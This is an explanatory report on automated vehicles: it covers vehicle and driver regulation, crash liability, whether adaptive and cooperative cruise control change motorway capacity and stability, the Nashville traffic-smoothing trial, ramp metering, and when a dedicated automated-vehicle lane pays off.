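In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. A Waymo with a steering wheel and pedals can meet the federal safety standards, so it needs no special federal permission to drive with nobody at the wheel. A vehicle without those controls may need an exemption, which federal law has long capped at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, has reviewed 81 of its standards to see how they apply to such designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. It is also updating its voluntary guidance chapter by chapter and will take comments until at least July 2027.

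State laws differ widely. California requires permits, and in November 2026 it used that power to take Waymo's driverless cars off its motorways. Since July, its police have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which settles the question of whom to ticket. Texas long let companies operate without state permission, but since 2026 it has required authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. A self-driving lorry travelling from Fort Worth to Phoenix has to comply with the laws of three states.

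### One function at a time, or the whole system?

Regulation 157 covers a single automated driving function and sets limits that a test house can measure, such as how long the car must wait for the driver and how hard it may brake. The newer Regulation 185 requires an argument that the whole system is safe. Japan's representative told the forum that Regulation 185 relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

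Fixed limits are easy to check and hard to dispute. A small country's approval authority can apply them without employing experts in machine learning, and a carmaker knows what will pass before it spends the money. But regulators can only write limits for functions they have already thought of. Regulation 157 can't be used to approve a robotaxi, and Regulation 171 needed a second series of major amendments less than two years after it took effect, because carmakers kept adding features.

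A safety case can cover any road and any design, but its value depends on who assesses it. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports the method but warned NHTSA that without independent assessment it could become "a documentation exercise". In Europe an authority would examine the case before sale, whereas under American self-certification the manufacturer might be the only one to assess it. Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to report the miles driven with the system on, because crash counts are hard to interpret without them.

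Carmakers raise different objections. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling cars in the United States, supported the global rules but told NHTSA that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful human driver". American safety standards must be objective enough for a company to test its own compliance. The Alliance also objected to the absolute requirement that the system's driving must not cause collisions, because sensors get blocked and other road users act unpredictably. It opposed including state traffic laws in a federal standard because many of them require judgement.

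Both organisations want measurable criteria, but they disagree about who should check them. Consumer Reports has the better case, because the evidence that would make outside checking unnecessary does not exist when a system first goes on sale. To show that its car matches human drivers, a manufacturer would need about 750 million kilometres without a death on American interstates, and about two billion on German motorways. Until then, the authority has to rely on a safety argument written by the manufacturer, which has an interest in accepting it.

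The general rules also lack some protections found in the narrower Regulation 157, which has always required the car to stop the film when it issues a takeover request. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed adding a similar requirement to the general rules for the start of any handover, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. They also proposed that the system be able to take back full control if the driver is not coping. Japan raised a harder problem in October. Some new systems use one AI model for everything from seeing the road to choosing a manoeuvre. Such a model is difficult to inspect, so the manufacturer can't easily divide its safety case into claims about perception and claims about decisions, as in the roadworks example.

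Both methods allow a staged roll-out. The UN set the stages in Regulation 157, allowing speeds up to 60 km/h first and 130 km/h later. Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer will choose the stages by setting its own operating limits and extending the safety case whenever it relaxes one. Aurora and Waymo already expand in roughly this way. Regulators who wanted automation to start on motorways would lose their simplest way to require this.

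### Who pays after a crash

Liability under supervised assistance is almost the same as in ordinary driving. The driver is responsible for watching the road, so the driver's insurer usually pays. A victim can also sue the carmaker, but has to show that the product was defective, and the carmaker will reply that the driver should have been paying attention.

Eyes-off driving removes that reply, because the law allowed the driver to look away and the data recorder shows that the system was driving. In Germany the keeper of a car is still liable for the damage it does, whoever or whatever was driving, and the keeper's insurer pays. British law has also required the insurer to pay first since the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, with a much better chance than against the maker of a Level 2 car. The FIA, the world federation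 of motoring clubs, wants an explicit principle on responsibility, and argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

Liability for deaths might cost a manufacturer roughly €1,400 per car over ten years, compared with the €6,000 BMW charged for its system. If 100,000 cars each drove 10,000 km a year with the driver's eyes off the road, they would cover a billion kilometres, and about 1.4 people would die each year at the German motorway rate. When a car was driving itself, German law caps the keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries in one crash at €10 million, twice the usual limit. If the manufacturer had to repay that maximum for every death, it would cost about €140 per car per year. The estimate leaves out injuries and damaged vehicles, but it includes deaths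 that other drivers caused.

On these figures, a carmaker could build ordinary compensation into the price of its cars. American punitive damages are harder to plan for. A jury award of $243 million after one crash would add about $2,400 per car across the same fleet.

In August 2025 a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. In April 2019 a man driving a Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her companion. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot should not have been available on such a road, and that Tesla had encouraged drivers to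 trust it too much. The jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver and one third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Juries give no reasons, so nobody can say which argument persuaded this one, and a verdict in one case does not bind other courts. But the verdict does show that Level 2 status does not shield a carmaker from liability. Even if every screen and manual says the driver is responsible, the carmaker can still have to pay damages if a jury decides that the design invited misuse.

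Even so, liability gives carmakers an incentive to favour Level 2. If two cars had nearly the same sensors and software, the maker of the one whose driver must watch the road would face fewer claims and win more of them. ETSC objects that the law then puts all the responsibility on a driver who has less and less to do. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both gave up eyes-off driving because of cost or weak demand, by their own account, so liability was probably not the main reason, but it is one of the costs that the higher price of an eyes-off system has to cover.

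The gap may narrow in Europe. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce, and lets courts presume a defect when the technical evidence is too complex for the victim to prove one. These rules cover both supervised and eyes-off systems.

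### Reserving a lane and charging for it

Route two needs a different kind of law, because a road authority can't simply take a lane away from the public. Michigan's legislature let the state transport department designate a road or lane as an automated-vehicle roadway, contract with a private company to equip it, and allow a fee for its use. Without that statute, Cavnue could have put up its poles on Interstate 94 but could not legally have charged drivers.

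The project depends on federal as well as state law. Congress paid for most of the interstate network on the general condition that it be free of tolls, with some exceptions. One exception lets a state charge for lanes it adds, as long as the number of free lanes does not fall. Michigan plans to convert an existing lane, so a compulsory charge there would conflict with that limit. Another exception lets a state admit drivers without passengers to car-pool lanes if they pay, but Interstate 94 has no such lane on this stretch.

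The remaining option is probably the Value Pricing Pilot Program, under which the Federal Highway Administration can let a state test charges that vary with congestion, even on existing interstate lanes. Approval under the program is less secure than a statute. New York used the program for its congestion charge in Manhattan, and in 2025 a new administration tried to withdraw the approval, which led to a lawsuit. A company that has to recover its construction costs over 50 years would want a more secure legal basis.

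Michigan's proposed fee is optional, and drivers could at first use the lane without paying it, so the state could present it as the price of a data service instead of a toll. That would be much harder to maintain once only drivers who had paid were allowed in the lane.

Reserving a lane without charging for it raises fewer problems under federal law, but police would have to enforce it. An officer can't tell from outside whether a car's automated system is driving or the owner has switched it off and is driving manually in the emptier lane. California and Nevada let Mercedes-Benz fit turquoise lamps that light up while Drive Pilot is driving, and UN experts have discussed marker lamps too. If the law required cars to broadcast their mode by radio, roadside receivers could check it instead.

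## Does automation raise motorway throughput in shared lanes?

Reserving a lane for automated cars means changing toll law and taking road space from other drivers, so it makes sense only if these cars add little capacity in ordinary traffic. The cruise control on sale today tends either to keep a longer gap than human drivers do or, at its shortest setting, to turn a small slowdown into a large one for the cars behind. Many people had expected automation to add a lot of capacity, because computers don't get tired or distracted.

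### From headway to capacity

When a full lane moves steadily, the number of vehicles it carries per hour is 3,600 divided by their average headway in seconds. Real headways vary with the driver, the speed and the road, but for illustration, if human drivers average 1.8 seconds, a lane carries 2,000 vehicles an hour. If half the cars use adaptive cruise control at a headway of 2.0 seconds, the average rises to 1.9 seconds and the lane carries about 1,895 vehicles an hour, a loss of about 5%.

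Drivers can end up with a longer headway than they intend, because the adaptive cruise control menu sets the gap between cars, while headway also includes the time a car takes to travel its own length. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the three gap settings of a 2023 Nissan Rogue as roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. At 100 km/h a five-metre car adds 0.18 seconds, so a lane full of Rogues would carry about 2,600 vehicles an hour on the shortest setting and 1,650 on the longest.

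Connected cars, those with cooperative adaptive cruise control, can close up only behind one another. Suppose they do so at 0.9 seconds and keep 1.8 seconds behind anyone else, as a human would. With a share *p* of connected cars scattered at random, only *p*² of following pairs benefit, so the average headway is

$$\bar{h} = 0.9\,p^2 + 1.8\,(1 - p^2)$$

Hussain, Ghiasi and Li (2016), in *Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, use a more general version that gives each kind of car pair its own headway. In their "conservative" case, connected cars follow one another at 0.45 seconds and every other pair keeps 1.8 seconds. In their "neutral" case, a pair of one connected and one ordinary car keeps 1.2 seconds, whichever is in front.

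| Share of connected cars | 0.9 s between connected cars | 0.45 s, conservative case | 0.45 s, neutral case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 2,060 | 2,320 |
| 50% | 2,290 | 2,460 | 3,100 |
| 80% | 2,940 | 3,850 | 4,840 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

With the 0.9-second headway, capacity rises only 2% when 20% of cars are connected, and half of the possible gain requires about 82%. If every new car had a radio from now on and owners replaced a fifteenth of all cars each year, the lane's capacity would be 2% higher after three years, 14% after seven or eight and 47% after twelve.

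The neutral case looks much better early on only because it assumes that, in mixed pairs, human drivers will follow a connected car at 1.2 seconds instead of 1.8. The radio gives them no reason to do so. There is some evidence that people close up when they see platoons, though it isn't reassuring. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Zhong, Lee and Zhao, 2021) describes a driving simulator experiment in which people drove beside a platoon of ten lorries 0.3 seconds apart. They left shorter gaps and spent more time less than a second behind the car ahead.

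### One tap on the brake

A lane reaches these capacities only while traffic moves steadily. If the first driver in a line of cars travelling at 100 km/h taps the brake and loses 5 km/h for a few seconds, the second driver reacts late and the gap between them shrinks. The second car then has to slow below the first car's speed to reopen the gap. The third car has to slow even more for the same reason.

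A line of vehicles is string stable if dips in speed shrink as they pass back from car to car, and string unstable if they grow. If each dip is 20% deeper than the one ahead, the ninth following car slows by about 26 km/h and the seventeenth stops. If each is 20% shallower, the fifth loses less than 2 km/h.

Traffic with human drivers is often unstable. In a Japanese experiment, 22 people began driving round a circular track at the same speed with equal gaps, and stop-and-go waves soon appeared without any outside cause.

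Engineers often describe cruise control with a single equation for the car's acceleration:

$$a = k_1\,(s - s_0 - Tv) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v)$$

Here *s* is the gap in metres, *s*₀ the gap at a standstill, *T* the time gap and *v* the car's speed. The number *k*₁ sets how firmly the car corrects a wrong gap, and *k*₂ how firmly it responds when the car ahead changes speed. For a car that responds without delay, dips shrink along the line if

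$$T\,(k_1 T + 2k_2) \ge 2$$

A carmaker can keep a line of cars stable by lengthening the gap between them, which reduces capacity, or by making each car respond more firmly, which passengers may find jerky. Any delay in a car's response makes stability harder to achieve.

### Cruise control on sale

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 American-market models from two makes, driving them for more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km) behind a lead car that changed speed according to a fixed plan. They fitted an equation like the one above, with a delay added, to each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest gap settings. The headways and capacities in the table are calculated from these fitted values, assuming five-metre cars travelling at 100 km/h.

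| | Shortest setting | Longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted time gap | 0.5–1.1 s | 1.7–2.1 s |
| Headway at 100 km/h | 1.2–1.5 s | 2.1–2.7 s |
| Vehicles per hour in a lane of such cars | 2,400–3,100 | 1,350–1,700 |
| Left side of the stability condition (2 needed) | 0.30–0.59 | 0.56–0.89 |
| String stable? | None of the seven | None of the seven |

The shortest settings would give higher throughput than human drivers if traffic never slowed. In a test, seven identical saloons on the shortest setting followed a leader at 50 mph (80 km/h), which then slowed by 6 mph. The drop in speed grew by about 23% from each car to the next. The last car slowed by 25 mph, to the speed at which its cruise control switched off and handed control back to the driver. The fitted equations had predicted a smaller drop, so they may understate how much slowdowns grow.

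In simulation, dips still grew at the longest setting, though much more slowly. The same saloon would need a time gap of about five seconds to meet the stability condition if its responses stayed as gentle. At that gap, a lane of these cars would carry fewer than 700 vehicles an hour.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got similar results with a line of cars. Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) found that disturbances as small as a slight change in the road's slope made the line unstable. The adaptive cruise control systems took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, which is no faster than many human drivers. Drivers could choose from a wide range of headways, so the systems' effect on capacity depends heavily on those choices. A later paper from the centre, *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, reports that most existing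 systems are unstable and that longer gaps steady the flow but reduce capacity.

Cars in a line can also overshoot their original speed when they accelerate again. When AA4CC, a control-engineering group at the Czech Technical University in Prague, had the lead car slow from 60 to 50 km/h for about five seconds, cars near the back slowed to 30 km/h and then sped up to 80.

Test results differ on how much longer gaps help. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of the field tests, cites data in which longer gap settings made a line of cars more stable, although all seven American cars were unstable at both settings. An unstable system isn't always harmful. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that moderately long lines of a 2015 electric car with such a system could still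 damp some disturbances.

These tests do not show whether cruise control is worse than people, and Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues warned that it might still amplify braking less than human drivers do. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares the two in a line of 25 cars, keeping the leader's speed the same and replacing the 24 human followers with a model of commercial cruise control. The researchers conclude that variation in how people drive helps to steady the line. Their automated cars all had identical settings, though, which is a harsh test because real traffic mixes makes of car and following gaps.

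Newer cars may do better than 2015 to 2018 models. But Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, found that short following-distance settings could amplify disturbances, and warned that current cars might fail even a simpler stability test.

### Simulations of connected cars

Estimates of how connected cars would affect motorway capacity come from simulation, because nobody has filled a motorway with them. The most commonly cited study, published in 2012 by Steven Shladover and colleagues at California's PATH programme, found that adaptive cruise control would hardly change a lane's capacity, whereas cooperative adaptive cruise control would raise it greatly once a moderate to high share of cars had it. Later simulations, many of them reviewed by Zhong, Lee and Zhao, mostly agree, although their numbers are hard to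 compare.

| What the researchers modelled | Share of connected cars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One lane without lane changes (Shladover's group) | 90% | 3,600 vehicles an hour |
| A motorway without a reserved lane | 10%, 20%, 30% | Throughput up 4%, 10%, 16% |
| 26 miles of Interstate 30 in Dallas | 10% to 70% | Highest throughput at 50% |
| 6 km of motorway with regular slip roads | 100% | 4,250 vehicles an hour per lane |
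| A merge, cooperative against adaptive cruise control | 100% | Capacity 49% higher |

The gains of 4% to 16% at low shares are several times what the *p*² formula gives for 0.9 seconds, so connected cars in that model must benefit from more than each other's presence. The 49% gain at the merge is relative to a road full of cars using ordinary adaptive cruise control, which may carry less traffic than a road of human drivers.

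Connected cars could do better than the *p*² formula predicts by grouping together. In *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025), simulated cars detect which nearby vehicles have radios, including the second one ahead, and change lanes to join them. Another option is to put cheap radios in human-driven cars, so that connected cars can follow them closely too. If all the other cars had one and their drivers still kept 1.8 seconds, a 20% share of cooperative cars would add 11% to capacity instead of 2%. The review reports that such radios, combined with reserved lanes, helped in a simulation of California's State Route 99 when few cars were connected.

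Real radio links also fail. When a message doesn't get through in the review's own simulation, the car lengthens its time gap from 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. The review also cites work showing that cooperative cruise control, at its current state of development, can make traffic less stable when ordinary cars share the road.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

Automation might steady the traffic already on the road rather than pack cars closer together. Researchers first tried this on a circular track with 22 cars, one of which could drive itself. Once a wave had formed, that car held a steady speed and let the gap in front of it absorb the stopping and starting. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), fuel use across all the cars fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. Automation was not essential, since fuel use also fell by 18%, from 21.8 to 17.9 litres per 100 km, in another run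 where a person drove the smoothing car by hand (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). It rose again when that driver stopped smoothing the traffic.

On a single-lane closed track, nobody can cut in. The University of California, Berkeley, and Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers universities formed the CIRCLES consortium to test the idea in real traffic. From 14 to 18 November 2022, it put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 south-east of Nashville, Tennessee, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. *CIRCLES*, the consortium's report to the US energy department, puts the test cars at "upwards of 2%" of local traffic.

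The team hired more than 150 people, including students, security guards and delivery drivers, to steer 97 Nissan Rogues and a few Toyotas and Cadillacs. It told them to switch on the experimental cruise control in their assigned lane. A small computer in each Rogue operated the car's own cruise control by imitating presses of the steering wheel buttons, so it could change the set speed in steps of 1 mph and choose one of the three gap settings, but could not command the brakes directly.

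A central server estimated where traffic was slowing and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Data from a commercial traffic service were about three minutes old, so the server combined them with reports the test cars sent every second. Software in the car, trained in simulation on recordings of real drivers, then chose the settings. A limiter kept the set speed between 20 and 73 mph and no more than 15 mph below the car's recent average speed.

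The team first planned one loop but feared that 100 cars leaving at the same exit would cause a jam, so it split them between two overlapping routes. Along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of the motorway, 276 cameras on tall poles tracked every vehicle.

#### What the cameras showed

The test cars did not remove the waves, and the researchers had not expected them to. Drivers had the controller on for 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% the next day, once they were more comfortable with it and the data links worked better. Lee and colleagues estimated every vehicle's fuel use from its speed, acceleration and the slope of the road, and mapped it by place and time. Estimated fuel use was higher inside the waves and uphill. On 16 November, one large patch of high fuel use at about 8:25 coincided with a group of test cars whose controllers were all off, and no patch as large appeared the next day. Two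 cars with the controller on damped another wave, which grew again as it passed four with the controller off, and then several cars with the controller on damped it again.

These observations come from two mornings, and bad traffic may explain both the inactive controllers and the high fuel use, since hard braking ahead or a car cutting in can switch the system off. Lee and colleagues say only that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution", and give no overall figure for fuel saved.

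The clearest measurement comes from one car. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed a Toyota RAV4 as it met a traffic wave in the third of four lanes on 16 November. The car used a different controller, which commanded acceleration directly. The paper compared the variance of vehicle speeds in the 1,400 m ahead of the car with the variance behind it.

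| Stretch behind the car | Variance of speed compared with the traffic ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | 58% lower |
| Up to 400 m | 52% lower |
| Up to 600 m | 52% lower |
| Up to 800 m | 41% lower |
| Up to 1,000 m | 22% lower |
| Up to 1,400 m | 5% higher |

The same wave passed undamped through the leftmost lane, which had no test car. Where there was a test car, the damping was strong but faded after about 600 m, or roughly 20 cars in dense traffic. This result comes from a single pass through one wave. When traffic was expected to stay below 20 mph and the controller had switched off, the driver followed its commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat read them from the computer.

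#### Fuel and throughput

The larger fuel figures come from simulation. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replays speeds recorded on Interstate 24 in a one-lane model and finds savings of over 15% in traffic with many waves when 4% of cars have the controller. That share of cars is up to twice the share in the road test, and the simulated cars never change lanes. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths from the same cameras to study what smoothing could save, rather than what the 100 cars did save.

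The experiment is even weaker evidence about throughput. For stop-and-go waves, the team looked for controllers that saved fuel without reducing throughput. Smoother traffic might let more cars through where a motorway narrows or slip roads join. The team tested this in simulation, but the published road results concern speed and fuel.

### Holding cars back at the slip road

A road authority can also steady traffic without changing any cars. Motorways often jam at slip roads, where joining cars make the lanes dense enough for small dips in speed to grow. Once a queue forms, drivers leave the front of it at longer headways than before, and flow typically falls by 5% to 15%. A traffic light on the slip road can prevent this by letting cars on more slowly. If a jam would cut a lane's flow from 2,000 vehicles an hour to 1,800, preventing it would preserve 200 vehicles an hour, which is what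 connected cars would add at a share of about 45% on the illustrative figures above.

Such lights are common in America, but most run on short cycles that don't adjust for the next slip road. On 1 June 2026 the Riverside County Transportation Commission (RCTC) began a trial on eight miles (13 km) of northbound Interstate 15 between Temecula and Murrieta, in southern California. Sensors in the road feed a program that coordinates the lights on three slip roads. Electronic signs also recommend a speed, according to RCTC's *Commission’s project incorporates smart tech to improve traffic flow along I-15* (2026).

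Drivers may have to wait four minutes or more to join the freeway, according to TechSpot's *California tests smart freeway that could make drivers wait four minutes* (2026). The drive takes ten minutes on an empty road and 25 to 45 minutes in the afternoon peak. A four-minute wait saves drivers time overall only if it shortens the rest of the drive by more than four minutes.

The trial costs $33 million, or about $2.6 million per kilometre, and is due to run for two years. RCTC has promised a public dashboard of results by the end of 2026. TechSpot reports that similar systems cut travel times by 35% to 65% in Australia and about 20% in Denver. Time saved on the motorway can reappear as queues on slip roads and city streets, so these figures should be read with care. The Colorado transport department's *Coordinated Adaptive Ramp Meter Pilot* reports that the department's 2022 trial also reduced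 crashes and total delay on the motorway corridor. A new Denver trial is also looking at nearby roads.

Ramp control works with cars of any age from the first day. It prevents the capacity loss that jams cause but can't raise capacity above the 2,000 vehicles an hour allowed by the headways human drivers keep. Connected cars have more potential to raise that limit.

### What a radio would add

Today's cruise control lets drivers choose between a long gap, which reduces capacity, and a short one, which amplifies braking. On this evidence, wider use in ordinary lanes would probably leave throughput about the same or slightly lower. Full automation could lower it further. A car that always kept enough room to stop for a stationary obstacle at 130 km/h would stay 166 m behind the vehicle ahead, and a lane of such cars would carry only about 760 vehicles an hour.

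The obstacle to cooperative cruise control is that the first buyers would rarely find another equipped car to follow. The radio is not the problem, as researchers working for Caltrans, California's transport department, built an early system by adding wireless equipment and new software to the existing cruise control of two Infiniti FX45s. Cars can drive more steadily without following another equipped car. The Joint Research Centre has looked at cruise control that uses the car's own sensors to watch more than one vehicle ahead, and the Nashville cars did their smoothing mostly through ordinary cruise-control buttons.

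Carmakers have little reason to offer string-stable cruise control, since it mostly benefits the drivers behind. Some researchers have therefore proposed requiring it, according to the 2025 review of field tests. Regulators could test for it before a car goes on sale by having the lead car in a line of test cars brake briefly.

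## At what share of automated vehicles does a dedicated lane pay?

A reserved lane lets connected cars follow one another from the first day, but it leaves other traffic with one lane fewer. Whether traffic as a whole gains depends mainly on the share of equipped vehicles, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of the break-even share.

### A four-lane example

Take a motorway with four lanes in one direction. A lane of human drivers carries 2,000 vehicles an hour, and a lane in which every car has cooperative adaptive cruise control carries 4,000. The road authority reserves one lane for connected cars and makes them stay in it. If they are a share *p* of the traffic, the human drivers must fit into three lanes that carry 6,000 and the connected cars into one that carries 4,000. The road's capacity is the smaller of the two limits:

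$$Q = \min\left(\frac{6000}{1-p},\ \frac{4000}{p}\right)$$

The table compares this with four shared lanes. Capacities come from the headway formula for mixed traffic, with 0.9 seconds between connected cars and 1.8 seconds otherwise. In the last column, connected cars can use any lane.

| Share of connected cars | All lanes shared | One lane reserved, compulsory | One lane reserved, optional |
|---|---|---|---|
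| 10% | 8,040 | 6,670 | 6,670 |
| 20% | 8,160 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 30% | 8,380 | 8,570 | 8,570 |
| 40% | 8,700 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 9,140 | 8,000 | 10,090 |
| 60% | 9,760 | 6,670 | 10,390 |
| 80% | 11,760 | 5,000 | 11,940 |

When 10% of cars are connected, the three ordinary lanes are full while the reserved lane carries about 670 cars an hour, a sixth of its capacity. At about 28%, the road carries as many cars with a reserved lane as with shared lanes. At 40%, every lane is full and the road carries 15% more than it would with shared lanes. Above that, the connected cars no longer fit into their lane, although the other lanes have room, and from about 45% the road carries more with shared lanes.

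Optional use removes the upper limit, because connected cars that don't fit in the dedicated lane can use the other lanes. The advantage then shrinks slowly, to about 10% at a share of 50% and under 2% at 80%. Optional use doesn't help at low shares, where the problem is an empty lane.

A compulsory lane would therefore be worthwhile only briefly. If connected cars replaced a fifteenth of the fleet each year, as in the estimate for shared lanes, their share would pass 28% after a little over four years and 45% after less than seven. By the same arithmetic, a second reserved lane would be worth adding at about 62%.

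Roads with fewer lanes need a higher share of automated vehicles, because a dedicated lane takes up more of the road. With the same headways, a compulsory lane is worthwhile when automated vehicles make up 38% to 56% of traffic on a three-lane carriageway, and 59% to 73% on a two-lane one.

All of this depends on the radio link. An automated car that relies on its own sensors and keeps an ordinary gap of 1.8 seconds needs as much road as a human driver, so a lane reserved for such cars carries 2,000 vehicles an hour, the same as any other lane. At best, when exactly a quarter of the traffic is automated, the road carries the same 8,000 as before. With a smaller share it carries less, and if the cars keep longer gaps than people do, it carries less at every share. A lane for robotaxis or eyes-off cars without radio links would need another justification, such as simpler driving.

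The calculation also matters only when the road is full. Hussain and colleagues point out that if demand is below capacity, reserving a lane doesn't change how many vehicles get through.

### Why simulations give different thresholds

Simulations can include factors the arithmetic leaves out, such as junctions, lane changes and drivers who choose another road. A group led by the traffic engineer Alireza Talebpour simulated two motorway segments in Chicago, comparing compulsory with optional use of the reserved lane. Optional use worked best, according to *Freeway network design with exclusive lanes for automated vehicles* (Chakraborty, Rey and colleagues, 2019), which also cites a study in which optional use helped only when many cars were automated.

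Zhong and colleagues simulated 9.3 km of a four-lane motorway with two interchanges. They set demand at 10,000 vehicles an hour, on a road that could carry only 6,500 with human drivers alone. *Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ivanchev, Knoll and colleagues, 2017) modelled all of Singapore's roads in the morning peak, with 309,000 vehicles and a reserved lane on each expressway. An American study, described in Roads & Bridges, simulated the evening peak on 4.5 miles (7 km) of Interstate 35W in Minneapolis. *The Effectiveness of Managed Lane Strategies for the Near-term Deployment* (2019) compared mixed traffic, priority access to an existing restricted lane, and a new reserved lane.

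| Study | Road | Share at which a reserved lane helps |
|---|---|---|
| Talebpour's group | Two lanes; four lanes | Above 50%; above 30% |
| Hussain and colleagues | Four lanes, demand above capacity | One lane from 12–14%, two from 51–57% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Four lanes, 10,000 vehicles an hour arriving | One lane from 50%; two lanes only match the others, from 70% |
| *The Effectiveness of Managed Lane Strategies for the Near-term Deployment* | Motorway with or without an existing restricted lane | Above 40% |
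| Roads & Bridges | Interstate 35W, replacing an existing restricted lane | Above 15% |
| Ivanchev and colleagues | 161 km of expressways and all other roads in Singapore | Never, averaged over all drivers |

The Chicago results are close to the worked example, which gives 59% for two lanes and 28% for four. Most of the other differences come from assumptions.

In the Singapore model, automated cars stay one second behind any vehicle, while human drivers stay 1.8 seconds behind. Automated cars therefore save the same road space in any lane, so reserving a lane for them brings no benefit in the model and wastes space when the lane is partly empty. Whether the model is realistic depends on whether an automated car can follow a human driver at one second without amplifying the driver's braking, which today's cruise control cannot do.

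The same study gives a useful formula for the share at which a reserved lane fills up. With *N* ordinary lanes beside it, and headways of *h*ₐ for automated cars and *h*ₘ for human drivers, this is

$$p = \frac{h_m}{N h_a + h_m}$$

With the study's headways, the dedicated lane fills when the share of automated vehicles reaches 64% on a two-lane road, 47% on three lanes and 37.5% on four. Singapore's roads average 3.14 lanes, for which the formula gives 45%. In the simulation, the lane filled at between 40% and 50%. Above that share, reserving lanes made almost no difference to travel times.

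Zhong and colleagues made a milder version of the same assumption. Even when the radio link fails, their connected cars aim for a slightly shorter gap than their human drivers, who aim for 1.4 seconds. Connected cars therefore help somewhat in shared lanes, which leaves less for a reserved lane to add. At a share of 70%, the road carried 9,700 vehicles an hour with one reserved lane and 9,600 without it. With two reserved lanes, the cars in them were about four seconds apart on average at low and medium shares.

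Hussain and colleagues get low thresholds because they assume very high demand. Under their conservative headways, at a share of 12%, four shared lanes carry about 8,090 vehicles an hour and three lanes of human drivers carry 6,000, so the reserved lane must carry 2,090 to match the shared lanes. Those 2,090 are 12% of arriving vehicles only if more than 17,000 an hour are trying to use the road, about twice what it can carry. At that demand, connected cars fill their lane by driving past a very long queue. If the mix of vehicles that gets through has to match the mix that arrives, as in the worked example, the same headways give a threshold of about 30%.

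The Minneapolis threshold is low because the study compared the connected lane with a lane that was already restricted. Interstate 35W has a "MnPass" lane for car-pools and drivers who pay a toll. Below 15%, that lane gave higher speeds and less delay than a connected lane would. Above 15%, the connected lane did better and could carry more than 2,400 vehicles an hour at full speed. Converting a restricted lane takes less road space from other drivers than converting a general one, so the result is of little use for judging most motorways. The engineers expected connected and automated cars to exceed 10% of traffic on city motorways between 2025 and 2030, but at the end of 2026 very few cars can follow another by radio.

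### Getting into the lane and out again

Michigan plans to put its dedicated lane next to the median, where most designs place it. A connected car joining a four-lane motorway from the slip road must cross three lanes of human drivers to reach it and again to leave. If the lane carries 4,000 cars an hour and each stays for 10 km, then in each kilometre about 400 cars an hour join and 400 leave, so a car crosses the ordinary lanes every four or five seconds.

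These crossings reduce capacity in both kinds of lane. When the reserved lane is full, its cars are only about 20 m apart at 100 km/h, so one of them has to slow down to let another in. In Minneapolis, traffic joining Interstate 35W crossed the path of traffic leaving for Highway 62, which limited each lane to 1,700 to 1,900 vehicles an hour. Congestion there was worse at low shares of connected cars than with none. Ivanchev and colleagues left out lane changes, so their results for reserved lanes are a best case. They cite French research which found that authorised cars may be unable to reach the reserved lane when the ordinary lanes jam.

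Moving into or out of a dedicated lane is more dangerous when its traffic travels at a different speed from the traffic beside it. The National Academies' *Dedicating Lanes for Priority or Exclusive Use by Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018), the main American guidance on the subject, is based on simulations of Interstate 66 in northern Virginia and US Route 101 in California. When few cars were connected, those in an exclusive lane drove about 30 mph (48 km/h) faster than the traffic beside them. At higher shares the difference was 10 to 15 mph. A car that joins the lane 30 mph slower than its traffic and accelerates at 2 m/s² needs nearly seven seconds to catch up, and the car behind gets 45 m closer in that time.

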